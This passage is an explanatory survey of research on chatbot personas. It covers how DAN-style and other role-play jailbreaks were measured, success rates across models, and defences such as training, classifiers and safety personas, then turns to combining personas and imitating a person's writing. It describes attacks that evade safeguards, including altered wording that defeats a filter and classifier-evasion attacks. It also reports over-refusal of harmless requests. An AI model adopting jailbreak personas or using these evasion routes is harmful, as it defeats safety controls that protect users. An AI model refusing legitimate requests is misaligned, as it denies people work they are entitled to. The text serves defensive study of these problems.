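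The number of attempts matters too, because a chatbot's replies to the same request vary. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, answered 58% of the requests within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, answered 5% within 5 attempts and 9% within 80. A fair comparison therefore gives the plain request as many attempts as the persona prompt.

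The simplest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to have a program search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count any reply without them as a success. This overstates success because a model can avoid those phrases without helping. It may write gibberish, repeat the prompt, or play the character without answering the question. DAN prompts make the problem worse because some of them told ChatGPT not to use its stock refusal phrases, so the search may only measure whether the model followed that instruction.

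In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. For attacks that used languages with little training data, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model judge that scored how harmful each reply was gave 2.7%. The judge may read those languages poorly, so the true rate could be somewhat above 2.7%. In a separate test, they sent each request 100 times without changing it. Phrase matching counted every request as a success at least once, while the stricter judge counted half of them.

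Phrase matching can also miss successful jailbreaks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks and found that in about a fifth of them, the model opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the requested material.

Most researchers now use a language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had the judge score each reply from 0 to 100 by how much practical help it gave, and counted 50 or more as a success. A disclaimer or a fictional setting did not lower the score. For DAN-style prompts that ask for two answers, they extracted the persona's answer before scoring, so that a refusal in the other answer would not affect the score.

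These judges also make mistakes. When Luo and Han labelled samples of replies, the best of four judges matched their labels on 82% of replies from undefended models, and the worst on 69%. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that most existing judges overestimate jailbreak success and that role-play text can mislead OpenAI's moderation tool. Accuracy depends on the scoring method as well as the model that applies it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods, most of which ran on the same language model, and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially.

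Franco dealt with this by using five judges from different companies and requiring four of them to agree. The strictest judge accepted 20.0% of the candidate successes and the most lenient accepted 66.5%, so a study with a single judge could have reported either rate.

### The 2023 measurements

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts that users had shared online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, mostly identified by the tags users had given them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The people who posted jailbreaks were mainly amateurs. Nearly four in five of the 803 accounts that posted them did so only once, although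 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by counting how many single-character edits would turn one into another. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find clusters among the links. This gave 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest large group. Users shared prompts from this group between 8 January and 11 October 2023, a span of 276 days. The record starts about three weeks after Walker's first version, and people may have kept sharing the prompts after the prompts stopped working.

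To test effectiveness, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups. They combined these with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked each question five times. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was not enough. The table shows the results for three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

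| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The baseline is high because the banned areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. The average therefore understates the prompts' effect on questions the model normally refused. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one. The prompts made it slightly less helpful with political lobbying, because some led it to refuse questions it answered when asked directly. GPT-4 averaged 68.5% with the prompts, the same as GPT-3.5, and 44.2% without them.

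By November, the average jailbreak prompt did much worse than asking the question without one. The new version refused even to add one and one when the request came inside a prompt that had stopped working, so it seems to have been reacting to the prompt rather than to harm in the question. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Altering one word in ten raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, which shows that the safeguard depended on familiar wording.

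Some users reported in the spring of 2023, before November, that DAN had stopped working. Their reports are hard to compare with the results from Shen and colleagues, who tested the versions that OpenAI offered to software developers and averaged over all 11 groups, not just DAN.

Personas designed as jailbreaks could also work well against GPT-4. In a 2023 study of "persona modulation", Shah and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 42.5% of cases, compared with 0.23% without the persona.

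### DAN in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still include DAN in their tests, mostly as an old attack that a model should withstand. Luo and Han tried three personas from Shen and colleagues' collection on older and newer models: DAN, "Developer Mode", and AIM, an amoral adviser named after Machiavelli. They tried each request five times, and the table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

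| Model | No persona | DAN | Developer Mode | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 57% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 46% | 33% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

DAN still helped an attacker on some small open models, but on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it did worse than asking directly. Luo and Han think that developers have trained newer models against these personas. They also suspect that a few of the requests no longer break current policies. If so, the DAN prompt may have turned some acceptable answers into refusals, much as it did when GPT-3.5 was given arithmetic questions in November 2023. Luo and Han left the most advanced models out of the main experiments partly because almost no attack succeeded in trial runs.

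Newer models also resist other kinds of jailbreak better. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on each newer model.

Franco tested more recent models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He applied six fixed transformations, including DAN-style role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco gives only the total for all six transformations, but even if every success had come from DAN-style role-play, its success rate would have been about 1.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. He did not run this test on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

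Small models can now resist DAN as well. Minder and colleagues combined 16 role-play templates, including DAN and Developer Mode, with 100 harmful requests and tried them on five models with 3 billion parameters each. An attempt counted as a success if any one of five replies succeeded, yet the average success rate was under 1%, so no single model can have reached 5%. The rate may be low partly because the models couldn't follow the prompts, since JailMeter's tests showed that small models sometimes score low on complicated jailbreaks for this reason.

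*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), by contrast, found that DAN was the most effective combined strategy in its collection of adversarial conversations, with a success rate of 31.8% after excluding one unusually easy task. The tasks included getting a model to reveal a secret word or its system prompt, so the figure does not measure harmful answers alone. The result still suggests that DAN's reputation as obsolete comes partly from tests that send a fixed template only once.

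Attackers who vary the framing succeed more often than those who paste in a fixed template. Franco had another language model rewrite each request using persuasion, such as role-play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. A single rewrite succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1. When the attacking model could try many rewrites and learn from the replies, the rates were 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75%. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two, which may partly explain its higher rates. These rates are far above those for fixed templates, and they fit the earlier finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that the scenario and task instructions in a role-play prompt contributed more to its success than the character.

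### Training against jailbreaks

The most direct defence is to add jailbreak attempts and suitable refusals to post-training. Its effect is hard to isolate in commercial models, because their developers change many things at once. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their own models' post-training from 0% to 60%. They found that jailbreak success dropped sharply once any safety examples were included, but fell only modestly further beyond 5%.

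Further training can undo this protection even when the new data is harmless. After Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect with DAN itself in *Objective Matters*. The more they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the more often DAN worked, at least with the two most common training methods.

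They argue that other training methods limit the damage, but their evidence is mixed. The method that did best, ORPO, trains a model on preferred answers while also teaching it to favour them over rejected ones. On the mathematics data, its jailbreak success rate was 6.8%, averaged over five jailbreaks and all lengths of training. Ordinary fine-tuning came second of the six methods, at 8.5%, although it was among the worst after long training.

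Training a model to refuse may make it refuse too often. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts closely resemble ordinary requests for games and stories, because both have the model play a character. A model trained to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks could therefore refuse harmless fiction.

Refusing more can also make a model look harder to jailbreak than it is. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the adaptive and persuasive prompts, while Fable 5 replied to 56.1%. Among the prompts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5, at 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's lower reply rate doesn't fully explain its resistance to persuasion.

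### Giving the model a persona during pre-training

The persona selection model holds that the Assistant is one of many characters a model learns in pre-training. If so, a developer might make the Assistant more robust by writing its character into the pre-training data. Minder and colleagues tried this with a method they call synthetic persona pretraining. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a collection of 500 billion tokens. Each comment follows a special marker and gives a character's first-person thoughts on the preceding text, guided by a written set of principles. To connect the Assistant with this character, post-training uses the same marker for the Assistant's replies, which are written in the character's voice.

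They compared three models that had seen the comments with two that had not. One of the three saw them throughout pre-training, one only in the final stage, and one at both times. All five then had the same post-training. Across eight kinds of attack, the three models that had seen the comments resisted better on average than the other two. Seeing the comments in the final stage was enough to improve resistance, but models followed the written principles more closely only if they had seen the comments from the start. DAN almost never worked on any of the five models, so it could not be used to compare them.

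The method made models more resistant to jailbreaks without making them refuse more harmless requests. Minder and colleagues tested smaller models trained with different versions of the method, which refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. Models trained without the comments had similar rates. SafeLM, an existing model with its own safety-focused pre-training, resisted jailbreaks better than the models trained with the method but refused 33.2% of the harmless requests.

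The pre-training comments may matter less than the post-training that follows them. When Minder and colleagues replaced the replies in the character's voice with ordinary ones, average jailbreak success in the smaller models rose from 13.9–19.4% to 35.1–43.7%, a range that includes the models that had never seen the comments. The resistance was also easy to remove. All five larger models became vulnerable when the researchers deleted the refusal direction from their parameters or changed the conversation format.

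### Monitoring activations

A developer can also check and correct a model's activations while it runs, as in the activation capping described earlier. Capping more than halved harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, but Lu and colleagues' ability tests did not directly count wrongly refused requests. There could be many of these, since Chowdhury and colleagues' changes to activations and Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors also caught harmless requests.

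### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier is a separate model that checks the user's request, the chatbot's reply or both, and blocks text it flags as harmful. A persona prompt assigns a role to the chatbot and not to the classifier, although the extra text can still cause the classifier to make errors. Early classifiers added little protection. In Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate of jailbreak prompts by 9.1 percentage points, and two other safeguards lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

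More recent classifiers do much better, especially in combination. Luo and Han tested several sets of defences on two small commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used five strong attacks and left out DAN and the other personas, which had already done worse than plain requests on the newer models. They also counted how many of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests the models wrongly refused with each set of defences. Without added defences, neither model refused any of them.

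| Added defences | Cut in attack success: GPT-5.4-mini | Cut in attack success: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers on the request | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% on both |
| Two on the request, two on the reply | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Two on the request, three on the reply, and a safety reminder in the prompt | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% |

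The cuts are relative, so a 90% cut would lower a 50% success rate to 5%. On GPT-5.4-mini, the second set stopped only slightly more attacks than the first but blocked more than six times as many harmless requests. Ordinary users would probably have fewer harmless requests blocked, because the test requests were chosen to sound dangerous. For example, a larger set blocked a question about a fictional character's credit card details.

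Determined attackers can still get past classifiers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest attack on deployed classifiers at the time, evaded them almost perfectly with almost no loss in answer quality.

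## What happens when personas are combined?

When a prompt gives a model two opposing personas, the model most often follows one and drops the other. Less often, it blends them or answers as each in turn. Which persona it follows depends on the position and wording of the instructions, and on how far each persona departs from the Assistant. When personality traits are added directly to a model's activations, the effects of some pairs add up, while other pairs weaken each other.

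### Three kinds of combination

A user can place one character inside another. For example, she might tell a chatbot to be an "unrestricted" AI and then have that AI write a birthday toast as her uncle Frank. The outer character sets the rules, and the inner one determines the toast's voice and humor.

She can also blend several traits into one character, such as a writing tutor who is both warm and blunt. The model then plays only one speaker, and every comment on her essay has to fit both traits.

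The third option is to have several characters speak in turn, as when an optimist and a sceptic debate a move to the countryside. DAN's paired answers had this form. One model can write all the parts in a single reply, or a program can call the model separately for each character. *NarrativeLoom* (2026), a storytelling system, uses separate calls to GPT-4o to send the story so far to ten writer personas at once, so that none sees what the others suggest. *SPASM* (2026) argues formally that separate calls can do anything a single shared prompt can, since a program can give every speaker the same instructions, and that they also allow different instructions for each. The proof doesn't show that the resulting dialogue is better.

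### When two personas disagree

A warm, blunt tutor is fairly easy to play, but some traits conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models eight pairs of opposing personas, including a buyer and a seller, a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and an introvert and an extravert. Each system prompt contained both personas, with no rule about which took priority. The models answered 20 ordinary questions per pair, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, and another model labelled the replies.

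The models followed one persona in 45% of replies, found a compromise in 30%, answered separately for each persona in 23% and refused in 2%. Half of the replies did not mention any tension between the personas, but when the researchers asked directly whether the two were compatible, 96% of answers raised a conflict.

Even the compromises often favoured one persona. About a third were off-centre by the main judge's scores, and more than half by a second judge's. The imbalance was clearest between buyer and seller, where 62% of compromises favoured the buyer. In another pair, one persona insisted on exact figures and the other on plain language. The replies almost never favoured the first. Counting digits, which did not require a judge, also showed that the replies contained far fewer of them than when the models had that persona alone.

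The way the prompt presented the two personas also changed the outcome. The models more often answered as each persona in turn when the prompt described each under its own name, and more often picked a side when it listed both sets of traits without names. On average, about 28% of replies would have had to change category for the mix of outcomes under one presentation to match the mix under another, compared with 3% for simple rewordings of the same presentation.

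### Position, authority and detail

Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two personas made little difference. Order matters much more when a model cannot even partly follow both instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions for software tasks, such as two different ways to capitalise a name. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

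A system prompt comes before the user's message, so a model that favours later messages may disregard the system prompt. When an instruction at the start of the system prompt conflicted with a later one, the Qwen 3 models followed the earlier instruction in 6% to 17% of cases, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, did so in 63% and 76% of cases. If personas behave like these instructions, a user could replace a deployer's persona more easily in Qwen than in gpt-oss.

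*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that models often ignore the rule that system prompts outrank users, yet respond strongly to social cues in the text, such as claims of authority or consensus.

There is less evidence on whether a detailed persona beats a vague one. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared persona descriptions of about 150 tokens with labels of about five, such as "You are a mathematician." The long versions generally had larger effects, both good and bad. But the comparison didn't separate length from specificity, and the researchers didn't test a detailed persona in direct conflict with a vague one.

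### The pull of the Assistant

Every added persona also competes with the model's default character. *ANIMASK* (2026) measured this by stopping 40 books and scripts partway through and letting six models act out the rest. At each of 3,846 decisions, it compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona. In three-quarters of cases, the model's default was already something the character might do. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. The characters remained recognisable, but the stories became flatter and their tensions went unresolved.

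*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It examined the internal features of a Gemma model and others as they played four characters. The role-play personas kept a large set of features associated with the Assistant, including some of its traits, but characters in a story the model narrated did not. A chatbot that speaks as Uncle Frank may therefore keep more of the Assistant than one that writes a story about him. Placing Frank inside another character could combine role-play and narration, so it is hard to predict how much of the Assistant would remain.

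### A DAN prompt aimed at personality

A jailbreak persona can be used to change a chatbot's personality rather than to bypass its refusals. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to make eight models friendly, confident and cheerful, and told them to stay that way even if a user tried to change them. They then tried to reverse this personality through the user's messages alone. One of their prompts was a version of DAN that asked for no forbidden content and described DAN as withdrawn, careless, uncooperative and quick to take offence.

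They measured the effect with questionnaires on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model rated how accurately each statement described it, and its answers gave a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. The researchers compared the scores before and after the attack:

success = 100 × (sum of the shifts in the intended direction) ÷ (4 × number of traits targeted)

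In the formula, 4 is the largest possible shift on the 1-to-5 scale, and shifts in the wrong direction count as zero. Suppose an attack aims to lower extraversion and raise neuroticism. If extraversion falls from 5 to 2 and neuroticism rises from 2 to 3, the result is 100 × (3 + 1) ÷ (4 × 2) = 50%.

The table shows results on a 44-item questionnaire. The last column covers the researchers' own method, which gives the model many examples of out-of-character answers instead of telling it to become someone else.

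| Model | DAN-style prompt | Out-of-character examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.3% | 82.3% |
| ChatHaruhi (for role-play) | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.8% | 79.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (for medicine) | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| o3-mini | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.6% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.5% | 95.6% |

The examples reversed most of GPT-4o's personality, so it was not especially stable. GPT-4o seems to have rejected the DAN prompt specifically, which fits Luo and Han's finding that DAN got no harmful answers from it. In most of the other models, the user's later description largely replaced the one in the system prompt. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

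Sandhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that placed characters inside several layers of fiction. It shifted personality more than DAN did in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less in the other six models, so extra layers evidently don't always make a persona stronger.

A questionnaire may exaggerate the change, because the DAN prompt specified which traits the models should have and the questions covered those same traits. When the researchers tested their own method in realistic tutoring, mental health and customer support conversations, human raters and a model judge found much smaller shifts. The shifts reached about 30% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, the two most vulnerable of the four models tested.

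### A safety persona against jailbreak prompts

A persona in the system prompt may hold up better if it asks for something the model already does. Hu and colleagues tested twelve personas on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One persona was a "Safety Monitor", which looks for possible harm in each request. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and three had a general manner, such as helpful or critical.

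On 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts, the Safety Monitor persona raised refusals from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The instruction "You are a safety monitor" alone raised them by half as much. One of the prompts told Qwen2.5-7B to play "ChadGPT", a character much like DAN. Qwen complied when it had no persona of its own, but refused as the Safety Monitor.

The benefit and the loss of accuracy both varied between models. The next table comes from a second comparison, in which the researchers matched the persona to the test. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

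| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused, without and with persona | MMLU accuracy, without and with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% → 69.6% | 71.7% → 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% → 68.4% | 59.8% → 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% → 29.1% | 68.4% → 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0% → 0% | 53.1% → 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0% → 0% | 52.6% → 34.4% |

Hu and colleagues think the R1 models never refused because their further training contained no safety examples and erased what they had learned before. A persona can strengthen a habit, such as refusing, only if the model still has it. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the Safety Monitor also refused harmless ones.

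The researchers think accuracy falls because persona prompts interfere with the recall of facts from pre-training, even as they strengthen what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusal. In their first comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and to 66.3% with the longest. Lost recall may not explain all of the errors, however. Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The persona may have disturbed how Llama chose an answer letter, even when it could still recall the answer.

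On open-ended questions, a matching expert persona raised scores out of 10 by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, and also improved writing. It lowered scores by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category had only ten questions, so the smaller changes mean little. In one case, Mistral correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be an expert mathematician.

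Hu and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of personas without the drawbacks. Their method, PRISM, has a model answer its own practice questions with and without a persona and judge which answer is better. It trains a small add-on to reproduce the persona answers the model preferred, and a switch that controls when the model uses the add-on. Qwen, Mistral and Llama then did as well on MMLU as they had without a persona. But Qwen refused only 62.0% of the jailbreak prompts, an improvement less than half as large as the Safety Monitor's, and Llama's refusals did not rise.

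Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* that personas can also make other jailbreak techniques more effective.

### Adding traits as directions

Researchers can combine traits without a prompt by adding the traits' directions to a model's activations. The result should depend partly on the angle between the directions. If two directions of length 1 are at right angles, their sum has a projection of 1 on each, so both traits get their full effect. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, the projection on each is 1.6, because the directions reinforce each other. If it is −0.6, they partly cancel and the projection on each is 0.4. Averaging the directions instead of adding them halves these figures.

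Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *PERSONA* that Big Five traits can be combined fairly well by adding and subtracting their directions. They found directions for both ends of each trait in Qwen2.5-7B, and most directions for different traits were nearly at right angles to each other. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Some traits hardly changed even when their directions were used alone. "Self-interested" rose from 7.7 to only 20.8 out of 100 at double strength, and "dependable" already scored too high to rise further.

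Other researchers have found more overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which directions could be added together when they were nearly at right angles, and another in which the Big Five directions depended on one another. Questionnaire results from Sandhan and colleagues also suggest that the traits are linked. When they changed a model's extraversion, its openness changed too, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.43 in people.

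*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covers all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. The researchers first separated the traits the model already showed strongly, which they call natural, from those that appeared only with steering. They then added the steering directions for two traits at a time, at full strength, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. Roughly, they counted a trait as surviving if its score stayed above 50 out of 100 and fell by no more than 20 points.

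| Pair | Both survived | One dominated | Both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steered | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steered traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Two traits weakened each other only when neither was natural to the model. In mixed pairs, the natural trait held steady, and the added one weakened if the two conflicted. This resembles the pull of the Assistant persona during role-play, since the natural traits are mostly the ones that post-training encourages. But Zeng and colleagues did not test random directions of the same size for comparison, so some of the damage may have come simply from changing the activations too much.

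Researchers have tried several methods to reduce this interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) applies the directions in sequence, on the grounds that the first changes the activations that the next one acts on. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares averaging the directions with removing their overlap, which means subtracting the part of the second direction that lies along the first. In the example with a cosine similarity of −0.6, removing the overlap restores the first trait's projection to 1 but cuts the second's from 0.4 to 0.04. The order in which a researcher handles two opposed traits can therefore determine which one is preserved.

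Similar problems arise when researchers combine changes to a model's parameters instead of its activations. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged the changes for five traits into one model and found that each trait was weaker than it was alone. The changes had cosine similarities above 0.3, which suggests that they altered many of the same parameters.

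## How do you get a model to write like one particular person?

A good way to imitate someone with an ordinary chatbot is to put several of the person's texts in the prompt, state separately what the new text should cover, and have the model correct its draft against the originals. Naming or describing the person takes less work, but tends to produce the chatbot's usual prose with a few added mannerisms. Fine-tuning (further training on the person's texts) takes much more text and effort.

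*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) treats personal style as a person's language habits, including the occasional quirks that set one writer apart. Style is separate from content, so an email can have all of someone's habits and still promise something she never agreed to.

Take an invented office worker, Joan Petrie, who looks after the building for a small insurance company. Her colleague Tom has invited her to a meeting about the office move, and she wants a model to decline for her. These are three of her earlier emails:

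> Sam, the third-floor printer is dead again. I've rung the engineer and he says Thursday, which I take to mean Friday. Use the one by the kitchen until then. Joan

> Dev, yes to the new chairs, no to the standing desks. We still have four standing desks in the basement that nobody stands at. Send me the quote by Wednesday and I'll sign it. Joan

> Alice, I can't find your parking form. You may well have sent it, my inbox is a swamp this week. Could you send it again before Friday and I'll do it the same day? Joan

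### Naming the person

The simplest way is to name the person in the prompt. This can work only if the model saw enough text by or about that person in pre-training. Learn Prompting, a beginner's guide from the GPT-3 era, recommends naming Mark Twain or the comedian Chris Rock to liven up a bland paragraph.

Even when a writer is famous, a model given only the name may copy the writer's characters and settings but miss the style. *Style Guides for AI Writing* gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle. A model asked for a story in his style will supply Sherlock Holmes, Watson and Victorian England, but may miss how he opens a paragraph or what he leaves undescribed. The guide recommends having the model explain the style before it writes anything.

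Joan has no public writing for a model to have learned from, so her name adds nothing except a signature:

> Dear Tom, Thank you for the invitation. Unfortunately, I will be unable to attend Tuesday's meeting due to a prior commitment. Please let me know if I can provide anything in advance. Kind regards, Joan

### Describing the person

A description gives the model traits to aim for, and it works for people the model has never come across. The model can only aim for traits that someone has put into words, however, and it often overdoes those. If Joan calls herself brisk and dry, she may get this:

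> Tom. Can't do Tuesday. Fire inspector. Try not to miss me. Joan

This is brisk, but Joan writes in full sentences and tells people what will happen next. She didn't mention either habit, probably because she has never noticed them.

#### lsusr's experiment with GPT-4o

In *I finally got ChatGPT to sound like me*, the blogger lsusr explains how to get the model to write the description itself. He posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and had published so much that he expected OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to have learned his style already. But when he simply asked for a post in that style, he got "10% me and 90% generic drivel". He thought the model was defaulting to the style of the average writer in its training data.

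He then asked GPT-4o what made lsusr different from similar writers, and told it to write a post that exaggerated those differences to the point of satire. Next, he asked it what was wrong with the draft and had it fix those faults. He also banned words such as "Bayesian", which similar writers use often but he rarely does.

He avoided describing himself because when he did, GPT-4o copied his description instead of his writing. If he told it to be "bold", for example, it focused on boldness and neglected everything else.

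Exaggeration may have helped because a plain request for lsusr's style moved the text too little from the average, while a request for a caricature moved it about as far as he wanted. He told GPT-4o to multiply "lsusr" by ten in its vector space, but this was an instruction in words and, unlike steering, gave him no direct control over the model's activations.

The result was a guide to becoming the most rational person on Earth in 30 days. lsusr thought it captured his tone well enough for satire, but not well enough for ghostwriting. In the comments he listed what was still missing:

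- It contained no jokes, and its wordplay was superficial.
- It wasn't unsettling enough. He wanted undercurrents of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.
- It kept to the consensus, where he would have gone against it.
- It used uninspired similes, could not use a metaphor to explain a theme, and took too many metaphors directly from Zen.
- It stated everything outright instead of leaving readers to connect the dots.
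- The sentences were fine individually, but the structure as a whole had little point.
- The method worked only for nonfiction. Stories did not sound like him at all.

Most of these faults concern thought and structure, which the self-description barely covered. GPT-4o had praised his restraint, humility and minimalist clarity, and some commenters compared this to the flattery in a horoscope. One noticed that the most distinctive lines were the easiest to turn into criticisms, and wondered whether asking for a neutral description would work better. That seems worth trying, since a model can't learn much about one writer from praise that fits many good ones.

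The evidence that the imitation worked is lsusr's own opinion and that of a commenter who thought the post sounded like him. This is one careful user's result, and he published only part of his prompt, so it doesn't show how well the method works in general. The imitation also depended on his being in the training data. Another commenter, who has written online for decades, said earlier models would not even treat him as someone they could imitate.

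### Giving writing samples

Putting samples of the target person's writing in the prompt lets a model pick up habits that nobody has described. Joan's emails show how long her sentences are, where she puts the news and how she signs off. Learn Prompting demonstrated this early on by giving GPT-3 some emails from a "Dr. Rodriguez" and asking for a new one to another patient. According to the guide, more text gives a better copy.

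The choice of samples matters too. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) gave three models four samples by the same writer and asked for a research abstract, a product review or a Reddit post. They used three measures of word overlap to compare each result with what the writer had actually written. Samples chosen for relevance to the task led to more overlap than random ones in all 27 comparisons. Shared subject matter also increases overlap, so part of this advantage may come from content rather than style.

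Samples that resemble one another also help. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six commercial models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Reviewers whose own reviews were most alike were the easiest to imitate for all six models. Being distinctive compared with other reviewers did not reliably make someone easier or harder to imitate.

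A model can also copy the genre of a sample. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a model given a creative story as its sample wrote many metaphorical sentences, and when given a grant proposal it focused on algorithms and improvements. Joan's emails to colleagues would therefore be a better sample than her holiday diary, even if the diary is longer and better written.

### Copied phrases and invented facts

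Suppose Joan pastes in her three emails and adds some notes. She can't attend on Tuesday at ten, the fire inspector is visiting then, and she will send Tom the floor plan on Monday. A first draft might read:

> Tom, I can't make Tuesday's meeting about the office move. The fire inspector is coming at ten, which I take to mean eleven, and my inbox is a swamp this week. I've asked Alice to go in my place. I'll send you the floor plan on Monday. Thanks so much for understanding! Joan

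The text already sounds more like Joan, but partly because the model copied two of her jokes. The model also took Alice from the parking email and invented an arrangement with her. Joan never thanks anyone in the samples, so the thanks at the end come from the Assistant.

Telling a model not to copy may not stop it. Gupta and Ishihara tested a simple prompt and a more detailed one that forbade copying sentences or phrases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 743 sentences exactly with the simple prompt and 690 with the detailed one. Sometimes it changed only the product, turning a complaint about convincing Fitbit to do something into one about convincing "the developers". The other five models copied far less.

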